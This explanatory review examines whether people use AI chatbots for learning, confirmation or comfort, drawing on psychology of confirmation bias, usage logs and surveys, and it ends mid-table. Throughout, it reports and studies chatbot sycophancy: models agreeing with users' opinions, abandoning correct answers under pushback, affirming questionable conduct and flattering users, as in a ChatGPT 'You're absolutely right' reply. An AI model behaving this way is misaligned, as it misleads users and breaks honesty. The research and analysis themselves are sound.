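# Whether and why people use AI chatbots to confirm beliefs and seek comfort

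## What it means to use a chatbot for confirmation, comfort or learning

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. People consult chatbots about homework, work tasks, medical worries, political opinions and family quarrels. Researchers disagree about how often people want to learn something from these conversations and how often they want agreement or comfort. This is hard to determine, partly because the same message can serve any of these purposes.

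Suppose a woman types to a chatbot, "My boyfriend cancelled our trip two days before we were due to leave. Was that wrong of him?" Her message doesn't show why she is asking. She may be undecided and want a judgment, or she may have already made up her mind and want to hear that she is right. She may feel rejected, in which case kindness would help her more than a judgment, or she may need advice on what to say when he comes home.

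Confirmation-seeking means using a chatbot to hear that a belief one already holds is right. Comfort-seeking means using it to feel calmer, less alone or better understood. Using it for learning means trying to find out something that could change what one believes or can do. A user who asks a chatbot whether she is right is using it for learning only if a "no" could change her mind, and she may well want comfort at the same time.

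People's assumptions about what the writer of such a message wants seem to depend on who they think is listening. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed crowdworkers messages that invited reassurance without openly asking for it. One group pictured a human listener and said what the writer was seeking, which they judged to be mainly care or validation for 94% of the messages. The other group imagined sending the same messages to an AI system and said what they would expect to get, and the figure was 58%. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The different questions make the comparison less reliable, since someone can want sympathy from a machine without expecting any. But a further task with more closely matched wording found a difference in the same direction.

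### Aim, request, reply and effect

Studies of chatbots often conflate four things. The aim is what the user hopes to get. The request is what the user asks for, openly or by implication. The reply is what the model writes, and the effect is how the exchange affects the user's beliefs, feelings and later behavior.

A person's aim in using a chatbot can easily differ from how they word the request, what reply they get and how it affects them. A woman may want to learn whether she is overreacting, but word her request as a complaint, get a reply that takes her side, and end the evening angrier than she began. A researcher who saw only the reply might wrongly conclude that she came for validation, meaning to be told that her feelings or views are reasonable, whether or not they are. An agreeing reply is evidence about the model, not about her aim. Even if she enjoyed the agreement, that wouldn't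 show that she had sought it.

It can be hard to tell what a user is requesting from how a message is worded. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 messages about romantic problems and recast each as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command. They then made a second set that presupposed the user was in the right, and sent all 2,400 versions to two models. Grammatical form alone did not systematically change how much the models sided with the user or spared the user's feelings. The presupposition mattered more. This result is rough because the automated graders often disagreed with the human ones. Still, it fits common sense, since "Was that wrong of him?" and "He was wrong to do that" can be the same request.

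### Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and selective exposure

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice or favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence" and contrasts it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. It therefore differs from confirmation-seeking, and a person who sincerely wants to learn can still show it.

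Seeking confirmation takes two forms that matter for chatbots. In one, people generate a hypothesis and test it by asking questions that will get a "yes" if they are right. The classic demonstration is Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing their own triplets. He told them whether each triplet fitted, and they were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

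The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers rising by two, tried a triplet like 10, 12, 14, was told that it fitted, and announced the wrong rule. Only six of the 29 students found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Those six had tried eight triplets on average, and more of these contradicted the ideas they had written down than fitted them. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average, with about one that contradicted their ideas for every four that fitted.

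The students had no obvious stake in "rising by two". They went wrong because 10, 12, 14 fits both the narrow rule and the true one, so a "yes" could not separate them. Nickerson puts the general point as a likelihood ratio:

P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

D is the observation and H is the hypothesis. The numerator is the probability of D if H is true, and the denominator is the probability of D if H is false. The further the ratio is from 1, the more one learns from the observation. Suppose H is "he was wrong to cancel" and D is "the chatbot says he was wrong". If a chatbot says this in 80 of 100 cases where the partner was wrong and in 20 of 100 where he wasn't, the ratio is 4, and the answer is evidence that he was wrong. If the chatbot agrees with whoever is typing, the ratio is close to 1, and the woman has learned almost nothing, however thorough the reply is.

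Chatbot users can make the mistake Wason described through the wording of a single question. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) gives the example of asking why some theory is "definitely true", which can lead the model to start from that premise. The article presents no data, but psychologists have studied the same habit in people who use search engines. They call it narrow search, which means wording a query so that it presumes one answer.

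The other form of the bias is selective attention, in which people notice or credit only the evidence that supports their view. Nickerson reports experiments in which Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence against a theory they favoured. Many failed to acknowledge it or distorted it, and later they remembered the evidence as fitting the theory better than it had. Similarly, the woman could receive a balanced reply and remember only the sentences that supported her.

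Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They search memory for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they find enough. But they don't realize that a different goal would have led them to recall different memories. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier work.

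On this account, people can believe what they wish only as far as they can find reasons for it. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* suggests that chatbots might be especially good at producing elaborate justifications for what people already believe or wish to believe, which would let wishful belief go further. Kunda also takes seriously an objection from the 1970s, when critics showed that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive. People's conclusions may just look likely given what they already believed. If the boyfriend has cancelled four trips, his girlfriend has decent grounds for expecting a "yes", so expecting one doesn't show that she wants it.

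Selective exposure means choosing sources because they are likely to agree with one's views. In the usual experiment, participants state a view and then pick what to read from a list of articles, half for it and half against. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of this kind and found a moderate preference for material that agreed with people's views (d = 0.36, a little over a third of a standard deviation). The preference reversed when opposing material was useful for something people were trying to do. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people seek out opposing views close to one time in three.

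This set-up fits chatbots badly because the woman gets one reply instead of choosing between labelled articles, and that reply may agree with her even though she didn't choose agreement. Her situation is closer to what Hart and colleagues call de facto selective exposure, where people see mostly information they agree with because that is mostly what their surroundings contain.

### Kinds of support, and sycophancy

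Psychologists classify the support people give one another by type. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this scheme to chatbots. Emotional support is understanding and care ("That sounds like a horrible disappointment"). Esteem support is validation and recognition of a person's strengths ("You were right to expect better"). Informational support is practical advice and new perspectives, such as suggesting that a woman ask her boyfriend what happened before assuming the worst. A single reply can include all three. Reassurance-seeking is narrower than comfort-seeking. It means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a fear is unfounded, as when a woman asks every night whether her boyfriend is about to leave her.

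Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user when that is not warranted. Early work tied it to truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, meant replies that match a user's beliefs at the expense of truthful ones. Later *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how models give advice, widened the term to social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. Four forms now recur in the research, and the cancelled trip can illustrate each:

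- Agreeing with opinions. She says that late cancellations are always a sign of disrespect, and the model concurs, as it would have if she had said the opposite.
- Dropping a correct answer under pressure. The model rightly tells her that the tickets are non-refundable. She offers pushback, an objection to what the model has just said, with no new facts in it, and the model backs down.
- Affirming the user's conduct. She has read her boyfriend's private messages to find out why he cancelled, and the model calls this understandable self-protection.
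- Accepting the user's framing. She asks how to live with a man who obviously doesn't care about her, and the model gives tips for living with such a man.

"Warranted" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) judges each of the user's claims before judging the reply. For example, a user might say that a man cancelled on her two days before, that she felt hurt, and that he doesn't care about her. The first claim is a fact, if true. Nobody else can check the second, but a model can reasonably acknowledge it. The third lacks adequate support, so endorsing it would be sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separately scores whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges what the person feels. A model fails on the evidence if it yields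 to "I need you to take my side" or refuses to change its judgement after the user produces proof.

Pulipaka and colleagues object that *ELEPHANT* counts acknowledging users' feelings as part of sycophancy, so warranted warmth can be scored as a fault. *ELEPHANT* found that models validated users' feelings in 76% of cases, far more often than human advisers did, but some of that validation may be ordinary decency. Other papers define sycophancy differently, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticizes the resulting ambiguity.

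Many explanations attribute sycophancy to preference training, which adjusts a model towards the responses that human raters or users score highest. In a common version, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which replies people will like, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to agree more.

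### What experiments, surveys and conversation records can show

Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people describe a personal situation and discuss it with a randomly assigned chatbot, either one the researchers had instructed to agree or a neutral one. People who got the agreeing chatbot rated it higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73) than the other group rated the neutral one, with no clear difference in informational support. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, the higher ratings can be attributed to the agreement.

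The setting, though, was artificial. The participants were paid American adults, and both chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. For a longer study, the team chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, because agreement could do the most harm there. Choosing such topics is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it doesn't reliably show how often the effect occurs in ordinary use.

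Tests on models alone are also sensitive to how they are set up. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on opinion topics 93% of the time when the prompt framed the exchange as a casual chat with a friend, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Companies also tend to tune their consumer apps for warmth, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out, so results from the programming interface that developers use may not apply to those apps.

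Surveys measure the motives people report. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation. People placed more weight on emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support (d = 0.64) when the listener was someone close to them than when it was an AI, and valued information about equally from both. Cheng and colleagues caution that such stated expectations may differ from what people prefer in practice. A more serious problem, if Nickerson and Kunda are right, is that people under the illusion of objectivity will honestly report that they wanted the truth. Surveys should therefore undercount unwitting confirmation, regardless of sample size.

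Conversation records show what large numbers of people type to chatbots outside the laboratory, but their motives have to be inferred. Nickerson recounts a similar objection to Wason's experiment, which the psychologist N. E. Wetherick raised in 1962. A student who proposes the triplet 3, 5, 7 may believe the rule is "rising by two" and expect a "yes", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers", so the choice does not reveal the intention. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot "Isn't it selfish to cancel two days before?" may want a "yes" or may be giving it a fair chance to say no. Wason had the students write down a reason for each triplet, but chat logs do not record a reason for each message.

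The records also need sorting into categories, which a language model may do badly. Cheng and colleagues had models score how much message writers wanted validation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was above 0.72 for the messages from their listener comparison. The models scored these messages much as people judge messages to other people, and didn't account for people reporting that they want less validation when the listener is a machine. A team that uses a model to label its logs could therefore count too many users as seeking comfort.

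## The view that most people come for information and practical help

The best evidence for this view comes from records of what people type to chatbots. In the largest samples, requests for explanations, instructions and help with writing far outnumber messages about feelings or relationships. These records are less useful for learning why people ask, because someone who requests information may also want agreement.

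### What people send to ChatGPT

In the best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI staff and academic economists sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message from each (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The sample covered only personal accounts. It excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18, weren't logged in, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

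The researchers saw only category labels and never read the messages. Software first stripped out names and other personal details, and a language model then labeled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the method, the researchers had people label a sample of public conversations and compared those labels with the model's.

One set of labels describes what the user wants from a message. Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means having the chatbot perform a task such as drafting an email, and Expressing covers messages that do neither. About 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

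When messages were sorted by topic, practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up about 77% of them. Tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, and general how-to advice for 8.5%. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

In July 2024, Asking and Doing had equal shares of ChatGPT messages, and Expressing had just under 8%. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Expressing to 13.8%, while Doing had fallen to 34.6%. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. So people were using ChatGPT more in their private lives, but it seems mostly for errands and questions. The growth in Expressing is only weak evidence of comfort-seeking, because the label covers any message that requests nothing, presumably including "Thanks, that worked."

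People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection would be about 50 million messages a day. The share of conversations that touch on these topics at some point is probably higher, since the team looked at only one message from each.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked risks of AI, describes a very different ranking from two surveys of AI use by Zao-Sanders, who relied mainly on anonymous Reddit posts. In the 2025 edition, personal support made up 31% of uses. Chatterji and colleagues think that such sources probably gave an unrepresentative picture. This seems right, since people are more likely to post about finding consolation in a chatbot than about using one to convert grams to ounces.

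### How often conversations are emotional

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted emotional conversations directly. Researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and analysed them with Clio, an automated tool that reports patterns across many conversations while keeping individual ones private. They removed requests to write stories, blog posts and similar content, then kept conversations in which people seemed to want interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or sexual or romantic roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

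The 2.9% figure depends heavily on which conversations are counted. Coaching included practical matters such as job search strategy, so some of these people were probably not looking for comfort. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance used a different category and found 6%. The figure also depends on the product. Most use of Claude is for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the rarity of such conversations is weak evidence of how many people want them.

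Anthropic also found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight loss advice. The low rate could mean that users wanted agreement and got it, or that most of them made reasonable requests.

Shares of messages or conversations don't show how many people have emotional exchanges. If 1,000 users send 100 messages each and 1.9% of the total are personal, those 1,900 messages could come from 19 people who talk about nothing else, or from 950 people who each send two.

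In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also included a randomised trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied individual users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection towards the chatbot and attempts to get support. They concentrated on ChatGPT's voice feature, and especially on its heaviest users, defined as anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. About 6,000 of these heavy users held most of their conversations in English, and the team calculated how often each of them showed each sign.

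For most signs, the majority of these people showed the sign in almost none of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's rates stayed flat or fell during the study, though a small group's rose.

This is fairly strong support for the practical view, because the team had picked people they expected to use ChatGPT emotionally. In a preliminary comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. Emotional use therefore seems to be a small part of what most people do with ChatGPT, though a large part for a few.

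However, the classifiers detect open displays of feeling. They probably wouldn't flag a conversation in which someone asks about a rash and feels calmer after the reply. In the same project's survey of about 4,000 users, both heavy and ordinary users of the voice feature said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical, but their answers suggest that some people get comfort from conversations that don't look emotional.

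### Newer records

OpenAI has since turned its study into a regular public dataset called Signals (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses of ChatGPT worldwide. Asking remains the largest category outside work. People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

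People also find more uses for the chatbot over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The published figures don't break down the new tasks, so some users who started with homework may have later turned to the chatbot for comfort too.

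These reports come from companies that benefit if the public sees their products as useful. Two researchers without that interest, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), checked the findings in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same main title as the OpenAI study. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, then used OpenAI's three labels to sort the 202,590 conversations, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people sought information declined only modestly, and the share in which they delegated a task did not grow. But the share labeled "expressing" rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country.

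That may be less of a problem for the practical view than it looks, because most conversations are still questions or tasks, and a conversation labelled Expressing need not be about comfort. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people can also mix personal disclosure with questions and tasks in one exchange, which a single label can't show. The participants were also unusual, since all did paid piecework online and two-thirds were men.

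*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated histories, sorted exchanges by the role people gave the chatbot. People treated it as an assistant or advisor in most turns and as a companion in a minority.

### What people do when an interviewer is watching

Interviews can show people's motives better than records can. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 26 people in India and 27 in the United States who followed the news and used chatbots at least once a week. The interviewees shared their screens, thought aloud while using a chatbot, and talked through old conversations. CNTI sorted their reasons for seeking information into four needs: to act and decide, to know what is going on, to understand it, and to feel something. The need to act and decide came first in both countries, and the need to feel something came last.

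Most of the examples are practical. One American went back and forth between two chatbots and law firms' websites to learn about their rights when immigration agents were active in the area. Two Indians asked for Bitcoin forecasts and traded on the answers. In a clear case of using a chatbot to learn, another American asked ChatGPT who had done better in a debate between candidates for governor of New Jersey, because they didn't want to hear only from sources that shared their politics.

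However, feeling ranked last as a reason to look for information, not necessarily as a reason to use a chatbot. CNTI chose people who keep up with the news and asked them mainly about information, and it acknowledges that the need to feel "was not a focus of our conversations". It also reports that interviewees did engage emotionally with chatbots, though rarely with the information itself. People may also be reluctant to show a stranger their most private chats.

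### What "Asking" leaves out

Two of CNTI's interviewees used chatbots in a way that looks less like learning. One, in India, asked ChatGPT why friends were accusing young protesters in Nepal of arson when live ammunition had killed some of them. ChatGPT praised the question, and when the user pointed out that footage of the shootings was easy to find, it replied, "You're absolutely right". The user then asked again with more context, and grew angrier when the answer still gave reasons why people might see things differently. The other, an American, asked Gemini for the worst provisions of a large tax and spending law, then for small ones that would hurt ordinary people, and then for more. CNTI concluded that this person seemed to choose prompts out of a need to nurture outrage.

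Most of these messages would probably count as Asking in OpenAI's statistics. Under the classifier's published instructions, a message counts as Asking if the user wants to be better informed or make a better decision. The instructions don't mention whether the user already has an answer in mind, so an open question and a leading one get the same label.

A message from the woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip could fall into any of the three categories. "Was that wrong of him?" would be Asking, "He was wrong to do that" would probably be Expressing, and "Write him a message explaining why he was wrong" would be Doing. She might want agreement in all three cases or in none.

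The topic labels also don't reliably show people's motives. In its examples, OpenAI classifies a request for tips on reducing stress as health and self-care, which is part of practical guidance. It classifies a request for an argument that the national debt is important as writing, even if the person already believes this and wants support for it. But it puts "What should I do for my 10th anniversary?" under relationships and personal reflection, so the 1.9% includes some ordinary planning.

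Academic researchers have used categories with the same weakness. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers and applied them to more than 1.8 million queries from four collections of real conversations. Information-seeking averaged 40% of turns, and 60% of those queries called for interpretation, judgment or advice rather than a plain fact. The paper does not separate learning from advice-seeking, because it treats both as ways of seeking information. Its examples include a plainly one-sided request for "positive reasons and evidence" about normalizing relations between Saudi Arabia and Israel. They also include a question from someone who may well have been hoping for a "no": "Does having a courthouse wedding before the ceremony make the ceremony less special?"

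None of this shows that confirmation-seeking is common. People who ask how to cook salmon or turn off a screensaver have little to confirm. In Ceron and colleagues' data, politics made up only about 2.3% of information-seeking queries. Health accounted for 9.1%, and moral values and religion, a category that includes personal relationships, for 10.1%. Defenders of the practical view can fairly argue that most questions are too mundane for anyone to want a particular answer. But they can't assume that all of the 49% of messages labelled Asking are open-minded inquiry.

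*How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 study, also takes the growth and high ratings of Asking as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. Ratings are poor evidence for this, since people can be very satisfied with an advisor who always agrees with them. And Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression was the highest-rated topic, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one.

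### Comfort along the way, and missing users

People may also find comfort without looking for it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support is becoming a common by-product of everyday chatbot use. On this account, someone asks for help with a task, mentions a worry, finds the exchange rewarding and later returns for more. Anthropic similarly noticed in its records that longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. So even if people first open a chatbot for practical help, comfort may be one of the reasons they come back.

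The records also omit some users and conversations for which comfort might matter most. Both companies' figures exclude minors, although practical uses seem to lead among teenagers too. In a US survey cited in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), 57% of teenagers reported using AI to find information, 54% for schoolwork, and 12% for emotional support or advice. OpenAI's sample also excludes deleted conversations, and people may be more likely to delete intimate ones.

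The biggest gap in this evidence is companion apps, designed for friendship or romance with an artificial character. If someone does homework on ChatGPT and spends the evening talking to a companion app, OpenAI's data would include only the homework. Anthropic cautions that platforms built for roleplay or companionship may show very different patterns of use from Claude's.

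## The view that many people come for comfort

Surveys find that far more people seek comfort from chatbots than conversation records suggest. Personal topics made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and 2.9% of Claude conversations were about support or companionship. But when pollsters ask Americans whether they ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, a tenth of adults say yes, as do a fifth of those under 30. This view requires only that comfort be one reason many people use chatbots, even if most messages aren't about feelings.

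### Who counts as a companion user

The largest figure for the general public appears in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, then narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the population in age, gender, race and education. It screened them in two steps. People first said whether they used language models such as ChatGPT at least occasionally. Those who did were then asked whether they had used AI for any of seven purposes:

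- to amuse or entertain themselves
- to share thoughts and experiences
- to get advice on personal matters
- for companionship when lonely
- to discuss their feelings
- to role-play situations they might face
- for romantic chat

Anyone who reported at least one of these in the past six months counted as an "AI companion user". The thousand people who qualified represented 27% of online adults, and only they answered the rest of the survey.

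Many of these companion users do seem to find comfort. Among them, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, and 55% that it validates their feelings. About 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. One wrote that AI was "my only real buddy that won't betray me."

Among them, 35% also said that AI sometimes seems to agree with them too much. The figure was 39% among daily users and 23% among those who used chatbots only a few times a year. So noticing the agreement doesn't seem to put people off, though heavy users have also had more chances to notice it.

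The 27% figure is flawed because it includes people who use AI only for entertainment. Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, at 66% (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Personal advice came next at 38%, so up to 62% of companion users could have qualified through entertainment alone. The true figure is probably lower, but someone who asked ChatGPT for nothing more personal than limericks about the family dog would count. One respondent who passed the screening described AI as a tool and added, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

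Counting entertainment as companion use also distorts comparisons between groups. Men were more likely than women to count as companion users (30% against 24%), but about equally likely to have discussed their feelings with AI. Among companion users, 73% of men and 58% of women had used AI for entertainment, while 28% of men and 37% of women had discussed their feelings with it. The last two figures work out to about 8% of all online men and 9% of all online women.

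The same multiplication gives a better estimate for all online adults. If 32% of the companion users had discussed their feelings with AI, then about 9% of online adults had done so. The equivalent estimates are about 10% for personal advice and about 5% for companionship when lonely.

Even people who said chatbots made them feel better may not have used them for that purpose. But 38% of the companion users in the survey agreed with a statement that does describe an aim: "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone." Those who agreed make up about 10% of online adults.

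### What other surveys find

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked more directly and got a similar result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for emotional support or advice". Ten percent of all adults did, or 20% of chatbot users. For companionship, the figures were 4% and 8%. Pew and Elon defined their populations and time periods differently, so the close match is partly luck, but two separate surveys now point to roughly one adult in ten.

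*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and over. Much of this gap arises because older people are less likely to use chatbots at all. In every age group, more people used chatbots to search for information than for emotional support, including 54% of those under 30.

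Surveys of teenagers and the youngest adults give broadly similar figures. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), published in JAMA Network Open, reports a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in early 2025. About one in eight had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22.2%, according to Scimex's press summary of the paper, *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*. In a similar survey of 1,727 young people a year later, the figure was almost one in five, Powell (2026) reported in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*. Most of these users had not told a parent, a doctor or any other adult.

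People in severe distress are also more likely to seek comfort from AI. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study in the journal Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking, covered 584 adults who use generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. People who were anxious about their relationships turned to AI more often, largely because they were more distressed. Those who tend to avoid closeness used it less for support, even when they were just as distressed as others.

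This is some of the best evidence for the comfort view. If respondents were ticking "emotional support" carelessly, we would have little reason to expect that answer to vary with how badly they felt. The Elon results are similar. Among the least sociable companion users, 64% said that talking to AI helped when they were upset, compared with 42% of the most sociable. But neither result shows what causes what. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots, or relying on chatbots may make some people unhappier, and we can't tell which from a single questionnaire.

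More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for support than think they help. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Between 27% and 33% were unsure in each case. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for support the most, were more negative about loneliness than adults overall, with 49% saying hurt and 23% saying help.

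These are mostly opinions about other people. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about themselves, 74% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, 16% said they helped, and 9% said they hurt. This casts some doubt on the idea that comfort is a main reason for using chatbots, but doesn't rule it out, since a conversation could calm someone for an evening without making them a happier person.

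### How a small share of messages can come from many people

The records and the surveys look contradictory mainly because they count different things. The records count messages or conversations, and the surveys count people.

Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each. Twenty-seven of them send seven personal messages each, and their other 93 are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. The remaining 73 people send no personal messages. Personal messages then make up 189 (27 × 7) of the 10,000 sent, or 1.9%. A researcher with the logs would correctly report that 1.9% of messages are personal, and a pollster would correctly report that 27% of people use chatbots for personal matters.

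More generally:

share of messages that are personal = p × m × s

Here p is the share of users who ever send a personal message, m is how many messages those users send compared with the average user, and s is the share of their messages that are personal. In the example, p is 0.27, m is 1 and s is 0.07.

The value of m is probably above 1, since heavy users are more likely to have personal conversations. In the Elon screening, 66% of daily chatbot users counted as companion users, compared with 30% of those who used chatbots a few times a year. If the 27 people sent twice as many messages as average, only 3.5% of their messages would need to be personal to reach the same total.

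The example uses Elon's 27% for illustration, but that figure is a share of online adults, some of whom never use chatbots, and it includes people who only want entertainment. Pew's 20% of chatbot users more closely matches the people in the records. With 20 people instead of 27, each would have to send nine or ten personal messages out of 100.

The two kinds of figure can both be true, but the surveys can't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT users mostly confide in it. If half the messages from 27 of the 100 people were about personal matters, those messages would be 13.5% of the total, about seven times what OpenAI found. The surveys fit much better with a large group who confide in it now and then, plus a small group who do so a lot.

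Some people probably seek comfort on companion apps, which the records from OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover, but the Elon results suggest this isn't the main reason those records show so little comfort-seeking. Only 8% of companion users had used Character.AI, the best-known companion service on the list, in the past six months, and 1% used it most. In comparison, 83% had used ChatGPT, and 54% used it most.

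The share of users who have had a personal conversation also depends on the time period. If 5% of users, selected at random each month, had a personal conversation, about 26% would have had at least one after six months (1 − 0.95⁶). The share of messages that are personal would stay the same. A pollster who asks about the past six months, or about "ever", will therefore get a higher number than one who asks about last week, even if nobody's habits change.

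The same people often return to chatbots for comfort, rather than different people each trying it once. In a survey of 12- to 21-year-olds reported by Scimex, about two-thirds of those who had sought advice from AI when they felt bad did so at least once a month.

Few people in the survey sought this kind of advice every day, though. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), a copy of the same paper, reports that of the 112 who had sought it, 10 did so daily or almost daily, 28 at least once a week and 41 at least once a month. Another 30 answered "hardly ever".

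### What the questions count, and what people remember

Part of the gap arises because most of these surveys count comfort and advice together. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", the study of distressed users covered emotional support or coping advice, and the survey of adolescents covered "advice or help" when sad, angry or nervous. A nervous adolescent who asks how to fall asleep before an exam would count in the last survey, even though they may only want information.

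The woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip is still upset when she asks a chatbot to help her word a message to him. In a survey, she could truthfully say that she had used AI for help when she was feeling sad or angry. In OpenAI's records, the same request would probably count as writing. Both labels are accurate, but they make comfort look common in the survey and rare in OpenAI's records.

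Definitions also explain some of the disagreement among surveys. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* says solid estimates are lacking largely because psychological support has no clear definition. It cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 16% of adults had used AI for their mental health in the past year. That is higher than Pew's 10%, even though KFF asked only about the past year and Pew asked about any use at all. "Mental health" may be a wider category, since it could include looking up the side effects of an antidepressant.

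In Elon's survey, the same thousand people answered several versions of similar questions. Rainie and Husser found that 20% chose loneliness from a checklist of reasons for using AI in the past six months, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. Similarly, 32% chose "discussing feelings" from the checklist, while 50% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. When asked how helpful AI is for talking about their mental health, only 26% said they didn't talk with it about this.

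The answers on friendship vary just as much:

| What respondents were offered | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI has "become somewhat like a friend or confidante to me" | 17% |
| They consider AI to be a friend | 31% |
| They think of their interactions with AI as a kind of friendship | 42% |

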